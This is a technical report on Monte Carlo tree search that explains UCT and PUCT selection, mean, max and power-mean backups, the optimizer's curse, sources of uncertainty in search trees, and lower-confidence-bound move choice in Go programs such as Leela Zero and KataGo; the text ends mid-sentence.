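# Pessimistic and lower-confidence-bound backups in Monte Carlo tree search

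## How Monte Carlo tree search values a move

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a family of algorithms that choose a move in a game, or an action in a planning problem, by growing a tree of possible continuations and averaging evaluations of the positions in it. These evaluations come from an evaluator, a function that estimates how good a position is and is today usually a neural network. Pessimistic variants replace the average with a lower number wherever the evaluations vary widely or might be badly wrong. This report examines whether that keeps the search away from continuations where the evaluator's estimates are uncertain, and what happens when the estimates appear certain but are wrong.

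Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, when Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* described Crazy Stone, a 9×9 Go program that grew its tree one simulated game at a time. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* gave a rule for guiding such a search and proved that it converges on the best action. The best-known descendant is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero combines the tree with a neural network, and played 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish without losing any.

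### One iteration on a small tree

Take a one-player puzzle in which every attempt ends either solved (1) or failed (0). The current position is the root, node 0, and three moves lead from it to nodes 1, 2 and 3. The search works in iterations, each of which adds one node, so after ten iterations there are ten nodes below the root. These are the ones near the top:

| Node | Parent | Visits | Solved | Average |
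| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (root) | – | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

(Node 1 has one visit more than its children together, because the search evaluated node 1 itself when it first got there.)

The eleventh iteration starts with *selection*. From the root, the program repeatedly follows the move that scores highest under its selection rule until it reaches a position with an untried move. Here the path runs from node 0 to node 1 to node 4, where earlier iterations tried two of the three moves. *Expansion* adds the position after the third move to the tree as node 11. *Evaluation* then assigns node 11 a value. In the original form of the method, this value is the result of a playout, in which the program plays random moves from node 11 until the puzzle ends. Suppose the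 playout fails, so the value is 0.

*Backup* carries that 0 up the path. Each node's visit count on the path rises by one, and its value becomes the average of all evaluations made at or below it. Node 4 drops from 3 out of 3 to 3 out of 4 (0.75), node 1 from 4 out of 5 to 4 out of 6 (0.67), and the root from 5 out of 10 to 5 out of 11 (0.45). Nodes 2, 3 and 5 lie off the path and keep their values.

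AlphaZero evaluates positions with a neural network instead of a playout. For each position, the network outputs a value *v*, its estimate of the expected result, and a probability for each legal move, which the selection rule uses later. If the network outputs a value of 0.6 for node 11, the same averaging gives 0.90 for node 4, 0.77 for node 1 and 0.51 for the root. (AlphaZero's own scale runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, but the puzzle uses 0 to 1 to simplify the arithmetic.) Playouts are noisy, so a second one from the same position may well give a different result, whereas the network returns the same value every time, including any error in it.

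Some problems hand out rewards along the way as well as at the end. For these, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave the general form of the backup. Their program MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also learns how its environment behaves. If the new node lies at depth *l*, the program sets *G*<sub>l</sub> = *v* there and works its way up one level at a time. A node at depth *k* on the path receives

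$$G_k=r_{k+1}+\gamma\,G_{k+1}, \qquad Q\leftarrow Q+\frac{G_k-Q}{N+1},\qquad N\leftarrow N+1,$$

where *r*<sub>k+1</sub> stands for the reward on the step from depth *k* to depth *k* + 1, γ for the discount on later rewards, *Q* for the node's running average and *N* for its visit count. Board games have no intermediate rewards and no discount, so *G* is just *v*. With two players, the program also flips the value at each level, since what is good for one side is bad for the other.

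### UCT and PUCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every node as a bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs, and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that looks best and the machines that might turn out better. Their selection rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

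*Q(s,a)* is the average result of action *a* in position *s*, *N(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried that action, *N(s)* is the number of visits to the position, and *C* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard choice is *C* = √2. A general inequality about averages shows that, if the payoffs are independent, the chance that an action's true mean lies above its average plus this bonus is at most *N(s)*⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand after ten visits. The score is therefore an upper confidence bound. Payoffs inside a tree drift as the search below them improves, so the inequality does not directly apply, and much of Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof shows that a bonus of the same form still works.

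On the small tree before the eleventh iteration, node 1 scores 0.80 + 0.96 = 1.76, node 2 scores 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.57 and node 3 scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the search selects node 1. After the failed playout, node 1 scores 0.67 + 0.89 = 1.56 and node 2 scores 0.33 + 1.26 = 1.60. The twelfth iteration therefore selects node 2, even though its average is half that of node 1.

AlphaZero and its relatives use a variant called PUCT, which brings in the network's move probabilities:

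$$Q(s,a)+\frac{c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}\,\sqrt{T(s)}.$$

*P(s,a)* is the probability that the network gives to action *a* before any search (the prior), *T(s)* is the total number of times the search has tried actions in the position, and *c*<sub>puct</sub> again sets the amount of exploration. MuZero sets *c*<sub>puct</sub> to 1.25 plus a slowly growing logarithm, which reaches only 0.04 after 800 visits. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, set it to 1.1 for the Go program KataGo. The same formula still appears in *OptionZero* (2025), which extends MuZero to plan with sequences of actions, and in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

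The prior can matter more than the results. Suppose the network gives the move to node 3 a prior of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, with *c*<sub>puct</sub> at 1.25. After ten iterations, node 3 scores 0 + 1.05 and node 1 scores 0.80 + 0.07, so the search picks node 3 again even though it has failed both times. Neither formula measures how much the evaluations below a move vary. The bonus depends on visit counts (and, in PUCT, on the prior), so two moves with equal counts and equal priors get the same bonus even if one move's evaluations vary far more than the other's.

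Both rules are optimistic because they give a move a bonus for what it might turn out to be worth. The program uses this bonus only to choose where to make the next evaluation, and it backs up the evaluation without the bonus. A program can therefore explore optimistically while backing up pessimistic values, and most methods in this field do some version of that.

Two devices in working programs resemble pessimistic backups but are not backups of that kind. The first assigns a value to moves that have no visits and therefore no average. KataGo gives such a move the value of its parent minus 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already tried. If the parent stands at 0.75 and the tried moves hold 64% of the prior, the untried move starts at 0.59. The *Alphazero Primer* for Lc0, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design, explains that moves with low priors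 are likely to be worse than those the search has already explored. The search uses this estimate for selection and discards it after the move's first real visit. The second device is virtual loss. A program that evaluates many positions in parallel temporarily scores each visit in progress as a loss, so that the next visit takes a different path. The evaluation replaces this temporary loss when it arrives.

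When the search ends, the original UCT returns the action with the highest average value. AlphaZero in match play picks the most visited move at the root, and some programs pick by a lower confidence bound. This final choice can also be optimistic or pessimistic, independently of selection and backup.

### Mean, max and power mean

The averaging in the example is the mean backup. If a node has *K* moves, move *i* has received *n*<sub>i</sub> of the *n* visits, and its average is *Q*<sub>i</sub>, then

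$$V_{\text{mean}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i}{n}\,Q_i .$$

For the root after ten iterations, this average is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.50. That arguably understates the root's value, because a player there would choose the move to node 1, which led to a solution in four of five iterations, and the failures at nodes 2 and 3 would then be irrelevant. Those failures lower the average only because half of the search's visits went to nodes 2 and 3.

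The max backup answers the complaint by passing up the value of the best move alone:

$$V_{\text{max}}=\max_i Q_i .$$

This gives the root a value of 0.80 if nodes 1 to 3 keep their averages. Taking the maximum at every level gives it 1.00. All three playouts through node 4 solved the puzzle, so its value of 1.00 passes to node 1 and then to the root. A root value of 1.00 implies certain success, although half of the ten playouts failed.

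Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed a rule that slides between the two, the power mean:

$$V_p=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i}{n}\,Q_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With *p* = 1 this is the mean, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum. At the root of the small tree (again with nodes 1 to 3 at their averages), *p* = 2 gives 0.59, *p* = 4 gives 0.68 and *p* = 10 gives 0.75. Dam and colleagues report that UCT with this backup learned faster and reached better results than plain UCT on standard planning problems. The backup adds a constant to tune and requires non-negative values. Its result also depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every value in the example, taking the power mean with *p* = 2 and then subtracting the 1 gives 0.53 at the root instead of 0.59.

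Dam and colleagues use only values of *p* from 1 upwards. Below 1, the formula gives values below the mean, approaching the minimum as *p* goes to minus infinity. Using these values as a pessimistic backup would be the wrong kind of pessimism, because a node's value would fall when some of its moves are bad, even if the evaluator had no doubt about any of the moves and the player would never choose the bad ones.

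Coulom measured the errors of the mean and the max on 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself. For each position, the program ran 2¹⁹ (about half a million) playouts and recorded its estimates along the way. The error of a backup rule after *S* playouts is the difference between its estimate and a reference value from 2*S* playouts, in points of the final Go score. The table gives the average error, which shows the direction of the bias, and the root-mean-square error, which shows the typical size of the error.

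| Playouts | Mean backup | Max backup | Coulom's "Mix" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | −3.32 / 6.44 | +37.00 / 41.70 | −1.43 / 5.29 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 / 6.26 | +7.91 / 9.48 | +0.13 / 3.06 |
| 16,384 | −0.57 / 2.34 | +0.01 / 2.45 | −0.19 / 2.10 |
| 65,536 | −0.50 / 2.03 | +0.23 / 1.83 | +0.01 / 1.70 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 / 1.85 | +0.25 / 1.49 | −0.02 / 1.39 |

The mean underestimates at every count. The max starts out wrong by 37 points on an 81-point board, and becomes more accurate than the mean between 33,000 and 66,000 playouts. Coulom explains the large early error by noting that, with many moves and few playouts, the move with the highest estimate is probably just the luckiest. "Mix", the rule that Crazy Stone used, gives more weight to the mean at first and shifts towards the value of the most visited move as playouts accumulate. Its lead should be discounted somewhat, because the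 reference values came from Mix itself and Coulom tuned Mix on the same kind of data. The difference between mean and max is far too large to be explained this way.

Kocsis and Szepesvári found the same problem when they measured how often search algorithms picked a wrong move. They tested several algorithms on 200 random game trees, with 200 runs per tree. Monte Carlo search with uniform sampling did worse when it backed up minimax values (the two-player version of max) than when it backed up averages, although the minimax version would eventually find the correct move. UCT, which also averages but concentrates its visits on good moves, found the correct move with about as many evaluations as alpha-beta, the classical minimax search of chess programs. Because the best move takes a growing share of UCT's visits, the average at the node approaches that move's value. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved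 that the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*.

Silver and colleagues gave a further reason to average when a neural network evaluates positions. They argued that the network's spurious errors "tend to cancel out" when averaged over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest errors up to the root. They offered this as an explanation of AlphaZero's success, not as a measured result, and it assumes that the network overrates some positions in a subtree and underrates others. If the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same way, averaging over those positions does not reduce the error.

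### The optimizer's curse

Coulom's remark about the luckiest move is an instance of a general result. Suppose a decision-maker makes an unbiased estimate of each option's value and picks the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will, on average, be worth less than its estimate. The bias comes from the selection, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive.

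The proof takes two lines, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Write *v*<sub>i</sub> for the true values and *ṽ*<sub>i</sub> for the estimates, let *c* be the option with the highest estimate, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \tilde v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b .$$

The first step holds because the true value of *b* is at least that of *c*, and the second because *c* has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages at least zero.

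The size of the excess depends on the number of options, *n*. In the worst case, all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expected excess is then the expected maximum of *n* draws from that distribution. Smith and Winkler computed it for up to ten options. For 100 options, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015σ between the highest and lowest draws. By symmetry, the expected excess is half of that, or about 2.51σ.

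| Equally good moves | Expected excess | Excess if σ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.25 |

If an evaluator is typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a position offers 100 equally good moves, the best-looking one will appear about 0.25 better than it is. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 evaluations per move cuts the typical error to a fifth and the overestimate to 0.05.

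Real moves differ in quality, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler also worked through three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors of standard deviation 1. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised the results upwards after they found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected excess is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original article, and the decision-maker finds the best option 73% of the time. The excess falls to 0.21 when the values are two standard deviations apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The effect is therefore strongest among moves that are close in value, which are also the moves a search spends most of its time comparing.

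Correlation between the errors also weakens this effect. If the evaluator overrates all the moves in a position by the same amount, no move gains an advantage over the others, and choosing among them adds no further overestimate. The shared overestimate still passes up the tree.

Tree search is especially prone to this overestimation because it picks the highest of several estimates at every node on the path and again at the root. Max backup passes the full excess upwards at each level. Mean backup dilutes it, but the selection rule still gives overrated moves more visits than their true values justify. The excess tends to be largest for moves with the noisiest estimates, so without a correction, a search that maximises over estimates drifts towards the positions its evaluator judges least accurately. For example, suppose there are ten equally good moves, nine with errors of standard deviation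 1 and one with errors of standard deviation 3. The noisy move has the highest estimate about 31% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if all the errors were the same size. When it does, its estimate is usually far too high.

That is the motive for pessimism. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian one that combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisier estimates less weight. If moves in general are worth 0.5 give or take 0.1, an estimate of 0.8 with an error of 0.1 becomes 0.65, and the same estimate with an error of 0.2 becomes 0.56. A correct prior removes the curse entirely, though Ben-Haim questions where the probability distributions would come from. Pessimistic rules use no prior and instead subtract some multiple of each value's estimated error, either once at the root or during every backup. Subtracting the same amount from every move would not change their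 order, so a penalty can improve the choice only if the program can tell which values are less reliable.

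## Four sources of uncertainty in a search tree

The average at a node can differ from the true value of its position because it includes too few evaluations (sampling noise), because the search has left continuations below it unexplored (incomplete search), or because the evaluator's estimates are wrong (evaluator error). The fourth source, outcome randomness, is chance in the environment itself, which makes the result of any single attempt unpredictable even when the average is exactly right. The literature usually calls outcome randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty and doubt about the evaluator *epistemic* uncertainty. The four sources have different remedies, and a program can measure one precisely while having no information about the others.

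### Sampling noise

If a node has *n* evaluations *x*<sub>i</sub> with average *x̄*, the standard error of that average is

$$SE=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

To keep the standard error up to date, a program needs only one extra number per node, the running sum of squared evaluations. Quadrupling the number of visits halves the standard error. In the small puzzle tree, node 1 had solved four of its five attempts, which gives *s* = 0.45 and a standard error of 0.20. Node 4 had solved all three of its attempts, so its standard error was 0, as if its value were certain. One failed playout then raised its standard error to 0.25. The formula is therefore close to useless at low visit counts unless the program also requires a minimum number of visits or assumes some spread in advance.

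The formula also treats the evaluations as independent draws from one fixed distribution. In the lecture slides *Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search*, Hsu (2025) describes programs that discard moves based on such intervals, and warns that this assumption needs checking in each application. Tree search violates it, partly because the selection rule shifts visits towards better moves, so later evaluations come from a different mixture than earlier ones. The early visits keep the average too low, and in tests reported in *Measurable Monte Carlo Search Error Bounds* (2021), the observed rate of overestimation with UCT was zero throughout the search. The spread at a node also includes differences between moves. If one move always leads to 1 and another always to 0, and each has half the visits, *s* is about 0.5 even though both moves' values are certain.

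Neural networks add a further problem. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the variance of an average of *n* evaluations falls in proportion to 1/*n* only if the evaluations are independent and unbiased, and that a network's evaluations need not be either. In the extreme case, evaluating the same leaf again adds no information. Their program follows many paths at once and often reaches one leaf several times, so it merges the duplicates and replaces the raw count with an effective sample size, 1/Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>², where *w*<sub>i</sub> is each distinct leaf's share of the total weight. For example, four equally weighted evaluations, three of them on the same leaf, give shares of 3/4 and 1/4 and count as 1.6 evaluations.

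### Incomplete search below a node

Suppose the search has tried two moves once each. One ended the game, so there is nothing more to learn about it. The other led to a position with thousands of continuations, and the search has explored only one of them. UCT gives both moves the same exploration bonus because their visit counts are equal.

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added a separate number for this, the tree-structure uncertainty σ<sub>τ</sub>. It runs from 1 for an unexplored subtree to 0 for one that the search has enumerated completely. A new leaf gets 0 if the game ends there and 1 otherwise. Every node above takes a weighted average over its actions,

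$$\sigma_\tau(s)=\frac{\sum_a m(s,a)\,\sigma_\tau(s_a)}{\sum_a m(s,a)},$$

where *s*<sub>a</sub> is the position after action *a* and *m(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried that action. An untried action counts as one visit with uncertainty 1.

Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. Move B ends the game at once, while move A leads to a second position where both available moves end the game. The first visit reaches the position after A, where the game is unfinished, so σ<sub>τ</sub> at the top is 1. The second visit passes through A and reaches one of the two endings. This lowers σ<sub>τ</sub> after A to 1/2 and σ<sub>τ</sub> at the top to (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1)/3 = 2/3. The third visit follows B and lowers σ<sub>τ</sub> at the top to (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0)/3 = 1/3. The fourth visit reaches the remaining ending below A, and σ<sub>τ</sub> is then 0 everywhere.

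Moerland and colleagues multiply the exploration bonus by σ<sub>τ</sub>, so that the search stops exploring parts of the tree it has already exhausted. They test this on the Chain, which has *N* steps. At each step, one action ends the attempt with no reward and the other moves on. Only reaching the far end gives a reward. There are only *N* + 1 ways to play the Chain, but standard search needs a number of iterations that grows like 2<sup>N</sup>, because both actions at the start return 0 almost every time. In their tests, standard search learned nothing on chains of 25, 50 and 100 steps, while the modified search learned on all of them.

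σ<sub>τ</sub> reaches 0 only through full enumeration, which limits its use in large games. Moerland and colleagues note that in Go every estimate of σ<sub>τ</sub> stays at 1 until the search reaches finished positions, so for most of the game their algorithm is identical to the ordinary one. Even when σ<sub>τ</sub> is 0, the mean backup can underrate a position, as it did at the root of the puzzle tree. If one ending below A has value 1 and the other two have value 0, the average of the four visits is at most 0.5.

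### Outcome randomness

An action that gives a return of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin has an average return of 0.5. After 10,000 tosses, the standard error of that average is 0.005, but the next return will still differ from the average by 0.5. The standard deviation of the returns, *s*, measures this variation and is not divided by √*n*. It settles at 0.5, and neither search nor training reduces it.

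To measure outcome randomness, a program records the returns below each action, for example as a histogram, or has a network predict their whole distribution. It can then calculate the standard deviation, or a low quantile if only bad outcomes matter. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a common approach in reinforcement learning, in which the distribution of returns measures outcome randomness and disagreement within an ensemble of networks measures epistemic uncertainty.

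That division is less clean when the distribution comes from a network. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) studied networks that learn to predict both an average and a variance. Any systematic error in the predicted average ends up in the variance, because the network's own error and a noisy outcome look the same in the data. If the outcome is deterministic and the predicted average is off by 0.3, the learned variance tends towards 0.09, as it would for a real standard deviation of 0.3. They showed the effect on an artificial curve with almost no noise in its left half, where the shape is hard to learn. An ensemble of networks fitted that half badly and estimated high noise and low uncertainty of its own there, when the reverse was true.

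### Evaluator error

The error at a position *s* is *v(s)* − *V*\*(*s*), the evaluator's estimate minus the true value. Programs use an evaluator because *V*\* is unknown, so every signal for this kind of uncertainty is indirect.

*Ensemble disagreement* is the most widely used. The developer trains *K* networks on the same data from different random starting weights and takes the variance of their outputs:

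$$\sigma^2_{\text{ens}}(s)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v_k(s)-\bar v(s)\bigr)^2 .$$

If five networks output 0.62, 0.58, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.55, their average is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.04. Outputs of 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.22. The networks should agree where training data is plentiful and may differ elsewhere. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) relies on this idea when searching over steps of written reasoning. Running *K* networks takes *K* times as much computation, so some programs instead use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and compares the results. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) applies this technique to a network that scores partial solutions.

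Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble captures only part of their error. Jiménez and colleagues compared a ten-member ensemble with a much larger reference set, made by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. The ensemble's variance was too small because its members had all learned from one dataset, so it missed the variation between datasets. Neither the ensemble's variance nor the reference set's includes bias, the error that all the networks share. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the error. Training a separate model to predict the evaluator's error from held-out results is more robust to bias, and KataGo's network has an output that predicts its own error.

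*Novelty measures* estimate how unlike the training data a position is. The simplest is a count of how often the position, or a coarse summary of it, has occurred. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a version for problems where almost no position occurs twice. Random network distillation (RND) uses a target network *f* with random weights that never change, and trains a predictor *f̂* to copy its output on the positions seen so far. The novelty of a position *x* is the remaining error,

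$$\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2 .$$

The target deliberately computes nothing useful. A predictor of the next observation would keep making large errors on coin tosses, even after seeing many of them, because the outcomes are random. The output of *f* is a fixed function that the predictor is capable of matching, so the predictor's error comes mostly from a lack of similar examples. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

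The RND error has no natural unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalised distance that does not correspond to a visit count, so an RND error of 0.02 does not imply a value error of any particular size. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the signal also disappears over time as the predictor learns to copy the target in general.

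*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the limit of infinitely wide networks, the expected RND error equals the variance of an ensemble with the same architecture. The formula for that variance contains the training inputs but not the training targets. In this idealised setting, training positions labelled with wrong results therefore lower both signals exactly as much as the same positions labelled with correct results. Finite networks may behave differently, but there is no reason to expect either signal to detect bad targets reliably.

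Novelty is a property of one position, whereas a value depends on everything that may follow. The *uncertainty Bellman equation* (UBE) covers that gap. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, gave the same treatment to variance:

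$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a').$$

Here ν is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state, which shrinks as data on that step accumulates. *P̄* is the expected probability of reaching state *s′*, and π is the probability that the player then picks *a′*. With discounted rewards, the sum is multiplied by γ². They proved that *u* is never smaller than the variance of the action's value over the environments still plausible given the data. It can be larger, and *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) later derived a smaller local term that makes the equation exact.

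O'Donoghue and colleagues add variances rather than standard deviations, and illustrate why with two options. One pays a single reward with variance σ², and the other pays ten small rewards with variance σ²/10 each. Because the ten errors are independent, the estimated totals have the same standard error, σ/√*n*, after *n* tries of each option. Adding variances gives this result, but adding standard deviations makes the ten-reward option look √10, or about 3.2, times as uncertain as it is.

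In a large problem, a network has to learn *u* as well, and it can be wrong in the same unfamiliar positions as the evaluator. For this reason, Oren, Spaan and colleagues, who bring UBE into an AlphaZero-style search in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), combine it with a novelty measure for positions outside the training data. They also stress that knowing the rules perfectly does not remove this uncertainty, since the value network still learned from a limited number of games.

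Better training reduces evaluator error, and deeper search can too. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) bounds the error remaining after an exact lookahead of *H* steps at γ<sup>H</sup> times the evaluator's largest error. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 35% of that largest error after ten steps and 12% after twenty. In board games, where γ is 1, the bound does not shrink with depth, so looking ahead helps only if later positions are easier to evaluate, which they often are.

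One possible signal from the search itself is the difference between the evaluator's value for a node and the average of the evaluations below it. According to its documentation, KataGo computes this difference during play, averages it over positions where the last two moves and the surrounding 5×5 pattern match, and subtracts a fraction of that average from its evaluations of such positions. This correction treats the average from deeper in the tree as more accurate than the evaluator's value. It can raise or lower an evaluation, so it is not inherently pessimistic.

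### Three hard cases

The first example is a lottery that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. A perfectly accurate evaluator returns 0.5. The standard error is 0 if the search uses this evaluator, and tends to 0 with repeated visits if the search plays the lottery out. The members of an ensemble that has learned the odds agree on 0.5, novelty is low, and the local terms of the UBE are close to 0. Only the spread of returns is large, at 0.5. A rule that subtracts a quarter of this spread scores the lottery at 0.375 and so prefers a certain 0.4. That may suit a risk-averse player, but it does not correct an error, because the estimate was right. Tree-structure uncertainty does not apply. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Asymmetric Trees* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the method, restricts it to environments without chance. This restriction makes sense because the recursion would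 mark the lottery as fully explored after one draw.

A network might give a value of 0.6 to a Go position unlike anything in its training data, where Black has a forced win and the true value is 1. Nothing here is random, so a distribution that puts 60% on a win and 40% on a loss describes a lack of knowledge about the position. Its standard deviation is 0.49, almost the same as the lottery's. Spight similarly points out in *On the accuracy of winrates*, a post on a Go forum, that a 60% winrate for White does not mean White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games from that position. Repeated evaluation returns 0.6 every time, so the standard error is 0. The novelty measure is designed for this case, and ensemble members will often, but not always, disagree too. However, an unfamiliar position with an obvious win gets the same high novelty score even if the network evaluates it correctly, so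 a penalty on novelty will sometimes reject good moves.

The third case is a subtree of a thousand leaves that share one error. Their true values average 0.3, but the evaluator overrates every leaf by 0.4, so its evaluations average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√1000 = 0.003, and a lower confidence bound two standard errors below the average is 0.694. This average is more than 120 standard errors too high. Ten thousand leaves would cut the standard error to 0.001 but leave the average at 0.7. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction in its convergence proof, which bounds sampling error separately from a bias that each layer of the tree passes to the one above.

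The sharing need not be total to do damage. If each leaf's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two leaves have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With ρ = 0.1, a thousand evaluations are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more leaves cannot raise that number above ten. Merging duplicate leaves when computing the effective sample size does not help, because these leaves are all distinct. To address this, Oren and colleagues' epistemic search averages the standard deviations of the evaluations below a node. If each of the thousand leaves has an uncertainty of 0.4, the node's uncertainty is also 0.4, whereas assuming independence would give 0.013. This amounts to adding standard deviations, which overstates the uncertainty when errors are independent but is exactly right when they are all the same.

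It still needs a high leaf-level signal, and whether one exists depends on why the leaves share their error. If the whole subtree is unfamiliar, novelty is high at every leaf. But if the network trained on many such positions with wrong targets, novelty is low and the ensemble probably agrees on the wrong answer. KataGo's comparison is also zero, since the values of the node and the positions below it are all 0.4 too high. The error can be detected only when the search reaches positions that the evaluator gets right, such as finished games, or when new training data contradicts it. Playouts have the same weakness, and *Analyzing Simulations* (2013) hypothesized that avoiding systematic bias matters much more in a playout than low error.

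| Signal | Source it measures | Sources it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error of backed-up values | Sampling noise | Incomplete search, shared evaluator error; outcome randomness averages out |
| Tree-structure uncertainty | Incomplete search | Sampling noise, evaluator error; invalid where there is chance |
| Spread of returns | Outcome randomness | Evaluator error, which it can report as chance; incomplete search |
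| Ensemble disagreement | Evaluator error on which the networks differ | Error common to all members; outcome randomness |
| RND and other novelty measures | Evaluator error from lack of similar data | Wrong training targets; the size of the error in the value; outcome randomness |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | Evaluator error from limited data, summed over future steps | Anything its local estimates miss; outcome randomness |
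| Node's value against deeper search | Evaluator error that deeper positions correct | Error shared by the whole subtree |

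## Choosing the final move by its lower confidence bound

The simplest pessimistic rule leaves the search itself untouched. The program selects, evaluates and backs up as usual, every node keeps its plain average, and only the root choice changes. When the search stops, the program computes a lower confidence bound (LCB) for each move *a* at the root,

$$\text{LCB}(a)=Q(a)-c\,\frac{s(a)}{\sqrt{N(a)}},$$

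and plays the move with the highest bound. *Q(a)* is the move's average, the fraction is its standard error, and the constant *c* sets how many standard errors to subtract.

The rule is a compromise between two older ones. One of them, playing the move with the highest average, is prone to the optimizer's curse. In Uberdude and dfan's *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, a Go forum discussion, Uberdude considers a move that shows an 80% win rate after a light search. Uberdude advises putting the move on the board and letting the program search it for as long as it searched its first choice, and says the 80% will probably drop fast.

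Playing the most visited move, known as the "robust child", avoids that trap, since the search stops returning to a move once its value falls. But visit counts are slow to reflect new information. In Oster and gordonr's *LC0 and MultiPV*, gordonr describes a chess test position that Lc0 took about six minutes to solve. With the program set to display its five best lines, the key move already had the highest score after three minutes. Oster attributes the delay to Lc0 ranking moves by visits, so a move that has overtaken its rival in value still has to overtake it in visits.

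### Leela Zero and KataGo

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, adopted the rule in version 0.17 in April 2019. The release notes list it as an improvement to root move selection but give no figure for the gain.

Wu, KataGo's author, wrote in a 2019 discussion on Leela Zero's project page that for KataGo the rule "easily adds +100 Elo or more at similar numbers of visits". The remark, quoted in the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023), does not include the number of games or the length of the searches, so it is best taken as a developer's rough estimate. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, which is a large gain for a change that needs no new training and almost no computation. By comparison, KataGo's *Releases* page puts the gain from a later rewrite of the whole search at zero to nearly 100 Elo, depending on the configuration, and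 *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* announces another search improvement worth perhaps 20 to 60.

Wu also remarked that the rule brought no clear benefit in the games KataGo plays against itself to produce training data, and that choosing moves by it may have made training worse.

KataGo's settings for the rule appear in *gtp_example.cfg*, the example configuration file that comes with the program. In the version of May 2024, the rule is on by default and works as follows:

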